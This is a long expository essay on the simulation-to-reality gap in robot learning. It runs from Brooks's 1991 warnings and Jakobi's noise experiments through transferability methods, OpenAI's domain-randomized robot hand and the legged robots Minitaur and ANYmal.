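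Brooks doubted the first two explanations, because so many people had tried so many variations that someone should have stumbled on a better one. He took the third, a lack of computing power, more seriously. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used essentially the same method as its weaker predecessors, but it was fast enough to seem to Kasparov as if it had a plan. Brooks gave most of his space to the fourth explanation, especially the possibility of a missing piece of mathematics, which he thought would be as non-threatening as computation and just as necessary. He pointed out that matter does not appear or disappear in the physical world, but a programmer must take great care to enforce this in a simulation. Sims's swimmers had twitched because their simulator failed to enforce a similar rule for energy.

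For AI, the first and third explanations have held up better than Brooks expected. He thought it unlikely that neural networks would improve dramatically with five layers instead of the usual three. Today's image recognition and language models use far more layers, data and computing power, and they do well at tasks he listed as out of reach, such as general object recognition. His doubts look stronger for artificial life. Standish changed a parameter that plausibly held Tierra back, and complexity still did not rise, though that was only one parameter. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) describes attempts by several groups to combine realistic physics like Sims's with evolution that has no explicit fitness score.

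Defenders of digital evolution mostly answer a different complaint, that their work is "only a simulation" and so has nothing to offer biology. Lehman and colleagues reply that evolution happens wherever there is copying, variation and selection, so a population of programs really is evolving. They also point to results from Avida, which Richard Lenski's group used to study how complex features arise. The group found that a difficult logical function evolved in about half of the populations. In several cases the path to it included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half. Following every step of such a path is much easier in a computer than in nature. This is a good answer to biologists who think the programs are irrelevant, but it doesn't answer Brooks's complaint, which was about how complex these systems are compared with the simplest living things.

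## Robot controllers evolved in simulation, 1991 to 2013

By 1991, several researchers wanted to evolve controllers for real robots. Evolution needs thousands of trials, so they expected to run most of them in simulation. Brooks discussed this plan that year, ten years before his essay in *Nature*, in *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a paper for the first European conference on artificial life. He warned of a danger, "in fact, a near certainty", that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

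Brooks's reasons had to do with sensors and motors. A simple simulated distance sensor returns the exact distance to the wall, but he wrote that a real one gives at best a fuzzy approximation of what it is apparently measuring, and often something completely different. He also thought a real robot's movements were very hard to simulate.

Brooks also expected simulators to create problems that real robots don't have. He gave the example of two simulated robots deadlocked over one cell of a grid. If a simulator divides the floor into cells and moves all the robots at the same tick of a clock, two robots can claim the same cell, and the researcher has to invent a rule for which one gives way. Real robots don't need the rule, because real floors have no cells and two robots hardly ever act at exactly the same moment.

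The alternative was to evolve controllers on the robot itself, which was slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve the ability to drive around without collisions. The run covered only 100 generations, at 39 minutes each. Someone also has to keep the robot powered, return it to the start after each trial and repair it when it breaks.

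### Thirty runs on a small wheeled robot

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex tested Brooks's warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. Earlier attempts to transfer controllers from simulation to real robots had given mixed results. Controllers evolved on a very crude model of a Lego robot behaved quite differently on the real one, while others, evolved in a manufacturer's simulator, worked almost as well on the robot as in simulation. The Sussex group suspected that successful transfer depended on careful measurement and the right amount of random noise.

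Their robot was the Khepera, a cylinder 5.8 cm across with two wheels. Eight infrared sensors around its body detected nearby objects, and the same sensors could also measure the brightness of the surrounding light. The group wrote equations for the robot's movement and sensors, then took readings from the real robot to find the constants. For each proximity sensor, the simulator traced ten rays outwards and added up their contributions:

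reading = Σ cos θ · (a/d² + b)

Here θ is the angle at which a ray leaves the sensor, d is the distance to whatever it hits, and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. The simulator updated everything ten times a second. The group also measured how much the real readings fluctuated, and could add random noise of that size to the simulated readings.

They set two tasks. In obstacle avoidance, the robot had to drive around a 50 cm square arena containing four cardboard cylinders. Its fitness was

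F = V(1 − √D)

where V is the total speed of the wheels and D measures how much the robot turned in one direction more than the other. Left and right turns cancelled out in D, so the highest scores went to robots that drove fast and turned both ways. In light seeking, the robot started at one end of a longer arena and had to reach a desk lamp at the other. Its fitness was higher the less time it spent far from the lamp.

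For each task, the group ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with the observed noise and five times with double that amount, making 30 runs. Each run tested 1,000 small neural networks, every one in two trials of 20 simulated seconds. That would have taken about 11 hours on the robot, but a workstation needed an hour or less. They then copied the evolved networks to the real Khepera and gave each one two marks out of 10, one for how well it behaved in repeated simulated tests and one for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. These are the averages:

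| Noise in simulator | Obstacles: match | Obstacles: quality | Light: match | Light: quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| As observed | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Controllers evolved with the observed level of noise did best on both tasks by both measures. Those evolved with too little noise usually behaved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, and those evolved with too much usually behaved less erratically.

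These numbers are limited evidence because each average covers only five controllers, and the researchers assigned the marks by eye. They could not think of a good objective measure. One very poor controller pulls down the average match for light seeking with double noise. Without it, the average would be 6.25, higher than the average for the group with no noise. So the experiment supports using realistic noise, but it doesn't show whether too much noise is worse than none.

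### Two ways to exploit the wrong noise

A controller can come to rely on an unrealistic noise level. One of the obstacle avoiders evolved without noise always turned through exactly 90 degrees. In the simulator, this kept it circling the room indefinitely without hitting anything, and it scored well. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it drifted out of the loop. It then hit things because its network did not use the sensors on one side.

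The other case was the light seeker with the very low mark, which had evolved with double noise. It used one sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. The network sorted the sensor readings into bands. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, and their readings fell into the lowest band, which was too weak to drive the wheels forward together. In the simulator, the excess noise regularly pushed both readings into a higher band at the same moment, so the robot moved forward and found the lamp almost perfectly. The real Khepera had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

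*Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) reports that Grefenstette and colleagues found it better to put too much noise into a simulator than too little, because noise encourages more general solutions. This common advice may well be right on average, but the second case complicates it, because a controller can use noise that is always present, just as it can use any other feature of the simulator.

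A simulator has to match how noise is related across sensors as well as how much noise there is. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, questioned the usual assumption that each sensor's noise is independent of the others. She placed two light sensors an inch apart, with separate power supplies, and recorded them for a minute. Their readings had a correlation of 5% with a 75-watt bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb at two feet, and 98% in a dim room with no lamp. Meeden presumed that some of the fluctuation was structured variation in the surroundings that both sensors picked up.

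Meeden then evolved Khepera controllers that had to keep the robot facing a light. With either kind of noise, performance fell sharply on the real robot. After further evolution on the real robot, controllers that had started with correlated noise scored 0.795 out of 1, and those that had started with the other kind scored 0.763. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it appeared at only one of the two noise levels she tried.

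### Simulators that leave almost everything out

Jakobi and his colleagues did not claim to have a general solution. They thought the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than most robots, and expected to need evolution on real hardware for more complex cases. Matarić and Cliff argued that the method would not scale up, because a more capable robot would need a more elaborate simulator, which would take so long to build or run that it would no longer save any time.

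In his 1997 paper, Jakobi argued that a simulator can leave out most of the world, because it only has to be right about the things the controller uses. A researcher can therefore pick a small set of interactions that are enough for the task, which Jakobi called the *base set*, and model them roughly. Everything else in the simulator is there only because a program has to return some value, and the researcher must keep evolution from relying on it.

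He gave two conditions that together are enough for a controller to transfer. It must depend only on the base set, and it must tolerate the errors in the simulator's model of the base set. The researcher enforces the first condition by randomly varying everything outside the base set, so widely that no controller can make use of it. The researcher enforces the second by also varying the base set itself, but only by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong. Only controllers that score well in nearly every trial survive.

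The variation has to happen between trials. The jittering light seeker had received the same excess noise in every trial, so its controller could evolve to rely on that noise. If some trials had been noisy and others quiet, a controller that relied on noise would have failed the quiet ones. Roboticists later adopted much the same idea under the name domain randomization.

Jakobi's first test was a T-shaped maze. As the Khepera drove down the corridor, a light shone on it from one side, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side, which required a simple form of memory. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, modelled only straight corridors. This was enough because the robot's infrared sensors reached only about 8 cm, so nearly everywhere in the maze their readings would be the same as in an endless straight corridor. To simulate the junction, the program turned the virtual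 robot by 90 degrees after a certain distance and placed it in the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall.

This left one important error. In the real maze, a robot at the junction has an opening behind it, but the simulator had a solid wall there. Jakobi made the readings from that part of the wall useless by setting them high in some trials, low in others, and changing them at random in the rest. He also varied the corridor widths, the robot's starting angle, the length of the lit section, the sensors' range, and the robot's slight tendency to steer to one side.

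Evolution took about four hours on a workstation. Running every trial on the robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then ran one of the evolved networks 60 times on the real Khepera, in corridors of three widths. The robot turned the correct way every time, even in a corridor narrower than any in the simulator.

His second test used a much worse machine. The Sussex *gantry robot* was a camera hanging from a motorised frame, which moved it around an arena as if it were on wheels. The camera looked into a slightly warped mirror, the drive belts were loose, and the motors often jammed. The robot had to approach a white triangle on the wall instead of a white square. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers for this task on the real gantry in about 36 hours. These worked roughly 80% of the time in the right lighting, but failed if someone opened the blinds. When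 the group hung up lamps that flashed at different rates, which they called the disco lights, the controllers failed completely.

Jakobi's simulator did not model the lighting. It gave each pixel a brightness from 0 to 15, using 14 or 15 for a white shape and 0 to 13 for the black wall. How the values varied within those ranges changed from trial to trial. Pixels that landed on the floor or ceiling could take any value, so they were useless to the controller. After about 12 hours of evolution, one controller found the triangle in 195 of 200 trials on the real gantry with the disco lights on. During one of the five failures, Jakobi was polishing the rails and his body was blocking some of the light.

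These results are impressive, but the improvement over the earlier controllers may not be due to the simulator alone. Jakobi first tried the same kind of network as the earlier group, and switched to a different kind after it repeatedly failed to learn the task in his simulator. The failed runs also illustrate a drawback of his method, since a controller that must cope with many different worlds is harder to evolve. The trial counts show that one chosen controller was reliable, but not how often a run of evolution would produce such a controller.

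Jakobi replied to Matarić and Cliff that the difficulty of building a simulator depends on the base set (the interactions between robot and environment that the behaviour relies on), not on how complicated the robot or its behaviour is. For example, simulating a maze with ten junctions would need no more physics than simulating a maze with one. He also reported using a minimal simulator to evolve a controller that let an eight-legged robot walk and turn away from obstacles. He admitted it was too early to know whether future robots would rely on simple interactions.

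### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, a group in Paris, object in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) that Jakobi left researchers with no general method for deciding what to vary or by how much, so each new task takes a lot of trial and error. Walking, for example, depends heavily on how feet slip against the ground, and it is hard to say what kind of noise would represent that. Jakobi had acknowledged that his guidelines were very general and did not guarantee success.

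"The Transferability Approach" (2013) proposes that transfer fails because high fitness in the simulator conflicts with *transferability*, meaning how accurately the simulator predicts a given controller's behavior. The highest-scoring controllers often exploit the simulator's errors. An engineer who knows a simulator's weak points avoids designs that depend on them, but an evolutionary algorithm that selects only for simulated fitness does not.

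One experiment evolved gaits for a four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor swung back and forth in a fixed rhythm, and two numbers determined the whole gait. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits in simulation averaged 1,294 mm, but the same gaits averaged only 411 mm on the real robot. The standard deviation on the real robot was 425 mm, so some gaits must have worked fairly well and others hardly at all.

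With only two numbers to vary, the group could map the results. They ran 5,500 trials in the simulator and another 5,500 on the real robot, which took about 15 hours of walking. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. The two maps agreed in a small region, where many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in the simulator and on the floor, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was accurate enough to find good gaits, but an algorithm that looked only for the highest simulated score could easily end up on one of the false peaks.

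The group's solution, the *transferability approach*, is to learn which controllers the simulator gets wrong and avoid them. It begins with a measure of disparity. For the walking robot, the disparity of a controller c is the sum of the squared distances between where the robot's centre was in the simulator and where it was in reality, at each moment t:

D(c) = Σ ‖p_sim(t) − p_real(t)‖²

Measuring this requires a trial on the real robot, so the algorithm does it for only a few controllers. It estimates the rest by averaging the measured values, giving more weight to controllers that behaved similarly in the simulator. Similarity is based on the distance the robot covered, the average height of its body and the direction it faced at the end. Evolution then selects for both high fitness and low estimated disparity. Every 20 generations, the algorithm picks the controller that differs most from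 the rest, tests it on the real robot and updates its estimates.

Mouret and colleagues argue that those few real trials are better used to learn where the simulator is wrong than to correct it or to predict fitness on the real robot, because recognising a bad prediction is much easier than making a good one. A simulator may, for instance, launch robots into the air when their feet hit the ground. Correcting that requires better physics, but a learning algorithm can find from a handful of trials that the simulator is unreliable for any gait in which the body rises above a certain height.

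On the walking robot, the transferability approach did better in reality than every alternative the group tried. Twenty trials of evolution directly on the robot gave worse gaits. Evolving in the simulator and then making small adjustments on the robot also fell well short, although the adjustments helped. Using models to predict real fitness from a few trials worked no better than direct evolution. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) later put the difference between simulated and real fitness at less than 10% with the transferability approach and more than 100% without it.

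The approach can miss the best solutions because it avoids every region where the simulator is wrong, including regions where the real robot would do well. It did not find the best gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm on the real robot. The walking task was also unusually easy, with two numbers to set and many good solutions. But Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) reported similar results in *The Transferability Approach* for a second task, a version of Jakobi's T-maze for a small wheeled robot called the e-puck.

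Cully and colleagues later applied the same idea to a harder problem, getting a damaged six-legged robot to walk. They used a simulator to collect thousands of different gaits, and then damaged the real robot. The simulator still modelled the intact robot, so its predictions were now badly wrong. An algorithm tried the most promising gaits on the real robot and used each result to choose the next. It found a good way to walk within about a dozen trials for every kind of damage the researchers tested.

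### Papers that never left the simulator

Most work in the field did not involve a real robot. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, published an open letter to researchers on Robohub, *Robot simulators and why I will probably reject your paper* (2014). He said that all of the many simulation-based papers he had reviewed in the previous couple of years had the same flaw. The researchers proposed a new algorithm, tested it in a simulator and declared that it worked.

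Many of these papers did not name the simulator. Researchers who had written their own often gave no evidence that it was correct. Some papers left it unclear whether the robot had a body with sensors or was just a point moving through space. Winfield wanted researchers to publish their code and explain how the simulator's limits might have affected the results. He admitted he had made most of these mistakes himself, including in one of his most cited papers, but that was 15 years earlier and he thought standards had changed.

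Winfield was especially wary of realistic graphics. Shadows and reflections borrowed from video games make a simulated robot look real without making its physics more accurate. When students proudly showed him their simulations, he made them turn off the graphics and show him graphs instead.

A study of the most popular ways to evolve neural networks for robot swarms gives his complaint some support. According to a press release from IRIDIA, a robotics laboratory in Brussels, most of the methods did well in simulation. On real robots, all of them performed unsatisfactorily and the differences between them practically disappeared, so a ranking published from the simulation results alone would have meant almost nothing for real swarms.

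Winfield's objection applies to papers that draw conclusions about robots. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis point out that some papers are instead about the evolutionary algorithm itself. They had used a simulator to show that it helps to reward robots for behaving differently from one another, and that argument didn't depend on accurate physics.

### How far Brooks was right

Taken literally, Brooks's prediction of near-certain, complete failure was wrong. Jakobi and colleagues reported that every controller's behavior on the real Khepera bore some resemblance to its behavior in simulation. They suggested that Brooks had very different robots in mind, which seems fair, since they had chosen one that was easy to model. The gantry is a stronger counterexample because its sensing and movement were as unreliable as anything Brooks described.

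He was closer to the truth about what happens without special precautions. When the Paris group evolved controllers for a walking robot in a simulator without such precautions, the controllers lost about two thirds of their score on the real robot. The people who succeeded took his warning seriously and measured the robot, randomised whatever they could not measure, or kept testing on the real robot. Better simulators alone did not solve the problem. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three physics engines and found that none was notably more accurate than the others. Evolution still produced simulated robots that flew apart, as Taylor and Massey's creatures had, because this let the main body travel fast.

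No single precaution works everywhere, because simulators are wrong in different ways. *Physical AI* recommends identifying which kind of gap between simulation and reality is causing the problem before changing anything. Random noise suited the Khepera, whose main problem was imprecise sensors. It is less clear how noise would help a robot whose feet grip the floor in simulation but slip in reality.

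Brooks's warning about artifactual problems is harder to check, because only a real robot can reveal them, and most evolutionary robotics experiments were still run only in simulation by 2017, according to Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis. They saw no sign that this would change soon, and doubted that any simulator would ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy. They wanted simulators to give a confidence estimate with each prediction, so that evolution could avoid the uncertain ones.

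## Robots trained in randomized simulations: a hand and walking machines

In 2017, researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI tried to make transfer work without an accurate simulator. They varied the simulator's errors each time, reasoning that a system that could cope with all the inaccurate versions might also cope with the real world.

Most of the work that followed used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. A neural network, called the policy, reads the sensors perhaps a dozen times per simulated second and returns a command for each motor. OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block with a robot hand. The reward at each step was the angle by which the block had moved closer to its target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. The training ran on 384 machines, which together produced about two years of simulated experience every hour.

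### Deliberately unrealistic pictures

In the first of these experiments, described in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to find an object on a table from a single webcam image, using only still, computer-drawn pictures. The program gave every surface in each picture a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern. It also varied the lights, the camera's position and angle, and the number of other objects in the scene. Since the colours changed every time, the network could rely only on an object's shape and size.

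The group tested the method on 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes. The networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures, but they were still accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter. Jakobi had varied the brightness of simulated pixels for much the same reason twenty years earlier, and others had already flown a drone with a policy trained on varied scenes. Tobin and colleagues showed that simulated pictures did not need to look realistic even when the task required some precision.

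In a later OpenAI experiment, a network trained without randomization did better in simulation than one trained with it, but failed on real images. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained both networks to estimate a cube's orientation. In simulation, the average error was 4.0 degrees without randomization and 6.5 with it. On real images, the network trained without randomization had an error of 129 degrees, about what random guessing would give, while the other's error was 7.8 degrees.

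### Turning a block

OpenAI also randomized the physics. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that moves its joints with tendons. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control. The policy had to turn a block on the palm to match a series of target orientations without dropping it.

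The group measured the real hand and adjusted the simulated one to match, but large errors remained. The simulator turned each joint directly instead of pulling on tendons, and it treated the fingertips as rigid. So at the start of every attempt, the program drew a new set of physical properties at random and kept them until the attempt ended. It generally centred the ranges on the measured values:

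| Property | Range, relative to the starting value |
| --- | --- |
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | 50% to 150% |
| Friction of surfaces | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

The program also shifted gravity slightly and changed how far each joint could bend. It imitated problems that the physics engine did not model, such as slack in the joints, delayed commands and tracking markers that briefly disappeared. The group added small random forces on the block to stand in for anything it had not thought of.

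The researchers also withheld the readings of the hand's touch sensors from the policy, because those readings depended on things like temperature and atmospheric pressure, which would have been hard to simulate. The policy received the positions of the fingertips from a motion-capture system, and the position of the block from either that system or three cameras.

To find out which of these measures mattered, the group trained five policies, leaving out different parts of the randomization. They ran each one ten times on the real hand and counted how many targets in a row it reached, up to a limit of 50:

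| Training | Median | Worst and best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All randomization | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| No noise in the policy's inputs | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| No imitation of missing effects | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| No randomization | 0 | 0 and 6 |

Ten trials of a single policy is a small sample, and even the best policy once dropped the block after one success. But the difference between 13 and 0 is too large to attribute to chance, and the group alternated between the policies so that wear on the hand would affect them equally. Input noise appears less important here because the motion-capture system was very precise. When the group used cameras instead, leaving out the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

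The fully randomized policy still performed worse on the real hand, with a median of 13 successes in a row, than in simulation, where its median was the maximum of 50. Counting successes in a row exaggerates the gap, though. If every turn had the same chance of success, a median of 13 would correspond to a success rate of about 95% per turn, and a median of 50 to at least 98.6%. By this rough calculation, the real hand failed about four times as often per turn as the simulated one.

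### How a policy with memory adapts

Jakobi's method looked for a single way of behaving that would work in every version of the simulator. A policy with memory can instead adjust its behavior during an attempt, because friction and mass stay the same throughout and the first few movements reveal something about them.

OpenAI used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from its memory in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, though they hadn't trained it to record this. On the real hand, the policy with memory managed a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, while two versions without it had medians of 3.5 and 3 and often got stuck. Andrychowicz and colleagues collected those results at different times, on a hand that needed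 repeated repairs, so the comparison is weaker than the one between the different kinds of randomization.

Akkaya and colleagues tested the idea more directly a year later, in 10,000 simulated trials with a Rubik's cube. The policy's first flip of the cube took longest, and by the end each flip took about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than at the start. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer and then the policy sped up again. When they disabled one of the hand's joints, failures jumped and then gradually declined. This is good evidence that the policy was adapting to the simulated hand. With the real hand, the researchers only had the impression that the policy dropped the cube more often early in a trial, which would fit with adaptation.

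### What wide ranges cost

Randomization makes training much slower. Without it, the policy needed about three years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block, which took 1.5 hours on OpenAI's machines. With full randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours on the machines, to reach the same score in simulation.

A wide range can also produce an overcautious policy. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared simulated four-legged robots trained with and without randomization. They varied one property at a time, such as the body's inertia (its resistance to being turned). The randomized controller did about equally well at every inertia value. The controller trained without randomization had a higher best score, but its score could fall sharply when the inertia differed from its training value. Averaged over all the tests, the randomized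 controllers scored lower. Tan and colleagues concluded that researchers should randomize only where necessary, and they chose narrow ranges for properties they had measured well.

Randomization also covers only what somebody thought to vary. OpenAI's hand could turn a ball only a few times in a row, perhaps because the group had not varied the settings for rolling. The edges of objects also sometimes caught in the real hand's screw holes, which the simulated hand lacked.

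### Ranges that widen by themselves

The 2018 policy learned entirely in simulation, but Akkaya and colleagues wrote that the project had taken months of adjusting the ranges by hand and checking the results on the robot. In effect, the researchers used real trials to correct the simulator, much as the Paris group's algorithm had used them to find where its simulator was wrong.

Later changes to the hand accidentally showed how closely that work had fitted one particular machine. By 2019 OpenAI had added rubber to the fingertips and changed the tendon pulleys. When the group ran the old policy again, its median on the real hand fell from 13 to 2, while its median in simulation was still 50.

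Their solution was *automatic domain randomization*. It starts with every property fixed at a single value, taken from measurements of the robot, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one property at random and set it to the lowest or highest value in its current range. Draw all the others from within their ranges.
2. Run the policy in that version of the simulator and record how well it does.
3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

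The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy can cope with them. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, while the real value is 9.8. The group measured the overall amount of randomization as

H = (1/d) Σ log(high_i − low_i)

where d is the number of properties and high_i and low_i are the ends of the range for property i. An increase of 0.69 in H means that the ranges have doubled in width on average.

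On the block task, H rose from −0.88 to 0.39 between the earliest and the most heavily trained policies, so the ranges became about 3.6 times as wide. The median on the real hand rose from 0.5 to 42. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for much longer, so these figures don't separate the two effects. Two policies that each trained for about 14 days with the same settings give a fairer comparison. The median was 11.5 with automatic ranges and 1 with the old hand-picked ranges. But nobody had readjusted the hand-picked ranges for the modified robot, so this mostly shows that the automatic method saves that work.

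Widening the ranges gradually also sped up training. In simulation, policies that faced the wide ranges from the start learned much more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the slower they learned. The group suspected that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a policy trained from scratch would never learn.

### The Rubik's cube

Akkaya and colleagues then had the hand solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy only had to carry them out, by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience and took several months, during which the researchers kept improving the simulator.

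They tested the policy ten times on one scramble, which took 26 turns of a face and 17 flips. To save labour, they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is equally difficult. The best policy completed at least half the sequence in six of the ten trials and all of it in two. These results gave the success rates of 60% for an easier scramble and 20% for a full one. Few scrambles need that many turns, so a typical cube would probably have been somewhat easier.

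In those trials, the cube contained sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the system had to work out the angles from camera images, it completed half of the sequence twice but never all of it. A policy with the old hand-picked ranges typically managed only two moves.

A 20% success rate over 43 moves corresponds to roughly 96% per move. The hand kept working for at least several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, but they did not measure how much these disturbances affected it. Training with a crude model of a cube was enough to teach a real hand a very difficult task, although the hand was far from reliable.

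### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research. The news came out in mid-2021, after Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, discussed it on Biewald's podcast episode *What Could Make AI Conscious?* (2021). The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data it generated itself. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach, but he thought it had "some components missing" as a route to artificial general intelligence, according to Oitzman's *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (2021).

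He also gave a more practical reason. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes him as saying that progress was enormous wherever data was plentiful, and that a lack of data had held the robotics work back. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), OpenAI added that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, were leading to faster progress.

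The complaint about data is striking, because a simulator is supposed to supply as much data as anyone wants. In 2017 OpenAI's researchers had written that training entirely in simulation, followed by a little calibration on the real machine, could produce general-purpose robots. Four years later, Zaremba evidently didn't think simulated data had been enough. But the closure is weak evidence about simulation, because a company can abandon a method that works for a more profitable one.

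Outside researchers disagreed about the lesson. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, told his followers that real robots were too slow and breakable to be a reasonable way to do reinforcement learning, and that the future was in simulations. Others quoted or described by VentureBeat stressed the value of real-world data. OpenAI later restarted its robotics work, according to The Robot Report.

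### Motors and delays in a four-legged robot

Meanwhile, walking robots lost much less performance in the move from simulation to reality. Tan and colleagues at Google worked with Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg. It was cheap, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes it as mechanically simple. In their first attempt, which used an ordinary physics engine, the policy learned only a slow walk in simulation, and the real robot fell over at once. The group traced most of the problem to the simulated motors and the timing of the sensors.

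The engine's standard motor worked out whatever force would satisfy the controller's command by the end of each time step. A real motor reacts to where the leg is now, so it can overshoot and start to oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced the standard motor with the textbook equations for an electric one:

torque = K × current

current = (V − K × speed) / R

Here V is the voltage that the controller applies, R is the electrical resistance and K is a constant from the manufacturer's data sheet. In the second equation, a motor gets weaker as it spins faster, because its rotation generates an opposing voltage. The equations still overestimated the torque at high currents, where a real motor's torque levels off, so the real robot often sank down or could not lift its feet. The researchers added a curve for this effect, and a simulated motor then followed almost the same path as a real one.

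The delay came from the robot's electronics. In simulation, the policy received sensor readings instantly, but on the real robot they were typically 15 to 19 milliseconds old. A controller that corrects for a tilt the robot no longer has can make it sway more and more until it falls. The group measured the delay by sending a motor a brief pulse and timing how long the sensors took to register movement. They then delayed the simulated readings by the same amount.

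Finally, they randomized the physical properties that they were unsure of or that could change in use. They varied the robot's mass by only 20% in either direction because they had taken a robot apart and weighed the pieces, but they varied its inertia by 50% because they had only estimated it. They varied the battery voltage from 14.0 to 16.8 volts to cover different levels of charge, and chose a range of friction that matched the robot's rubber feet on various carpets.

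With these changes the policy learned to gallop. The simulated robot ran at 1.34 metres per second and the real one at 1.18, which is 12% slower. A second gait, trotting, was slightly faster in reality than in simulation. Both gaits were about as fast as those the manufacturer's experts had designed by hand, but galloping used 35% less power and trotting 23% less.

Another experiment tested whether randomization could make up for the badly simulated motors. The researchers trained 100 controllers with the original simulator, 100 with the original simulator plus random shoves to the robot's body, and 100 with the improved simulator plus shoves. They ran the best three from each group on the real robot, three times each. All of them had done well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did comparably well in reality. The shoves did not prepare controllers for a delay that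 was missing from the original simulator.

Giving the policy less information also helped. Policies that received the angles of all eight motors scored higher in simulation than those that received only four numbers describing how the body was tilting, but they did worse on the real robot. Tan and colleagues thought the extra readings had given the policies more details of the simulator to depend on.

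### A motor model learned from four minutes of data

Textbook equations worked for Minitaur because its motors drive the legs directly. ETH Zurich used ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog with a spring between each motor and its joint. An earlier attempt to describe these motors with equations needed nearly a hundred parameters, many of them hard to measure.

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues replaced the equations with a small neural network. It predicted the torque a joint would produce from the joint's speed and the distance between its actual and commanded positions, now and at two moments in the previous fiftieth of a second. The network could therefore capture everything between the command and the movement, including springs, friction, software and delays, without anyone describing each one separately.

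To collect training data, the group had the robot move its feet up and down at many different speeds while someone pushed it. Because the robot has twelve identical joints, this produced more than a million measurements in less than four minutes. The range of speeds had to be wide because the simulated robot developed unnatural vibrations when it was too narrow. On new data from walking, the network's typical error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model of an ideal motor that responds instantly.

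The researchers put this network inside an ordinary physics engine, which simulated the robot's rigid body and the contact between its feet and the ground. They also trained on 30 versions of the robot with slightly different masses and proportions. The combined simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on one desktop computer, and no training run took more than 11 hours.

The learned motor model was essential. Policies trained with ideal motors, or with equations the group had spent more than a week tuning, could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. With the learned model, ANYmal reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 in reality, a loss of about 5%. The robot's previous record was 1.2. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the group tried, including one nearly upside down. That policy needed a small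 adjustment after its first day on the hardware.

These controllers also tolerated changes to the machine better than OpenAI's had. The researchers ran them unchanged for more than three months while other people altered the robot, adding about 2 kg of equipment and fitting one drive with a spring three times as stiff.

### Why legs transferred sooner than hands

Walking was not obviously the easier problem beforehand. Tan and colleagues thought the reality gap was especially harmful in walking, because a tiny error when a foot touches or leaves the ground can lead to a completely different outcome. None of these groups compared legs with hands, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but their experiments suggest a few differences.

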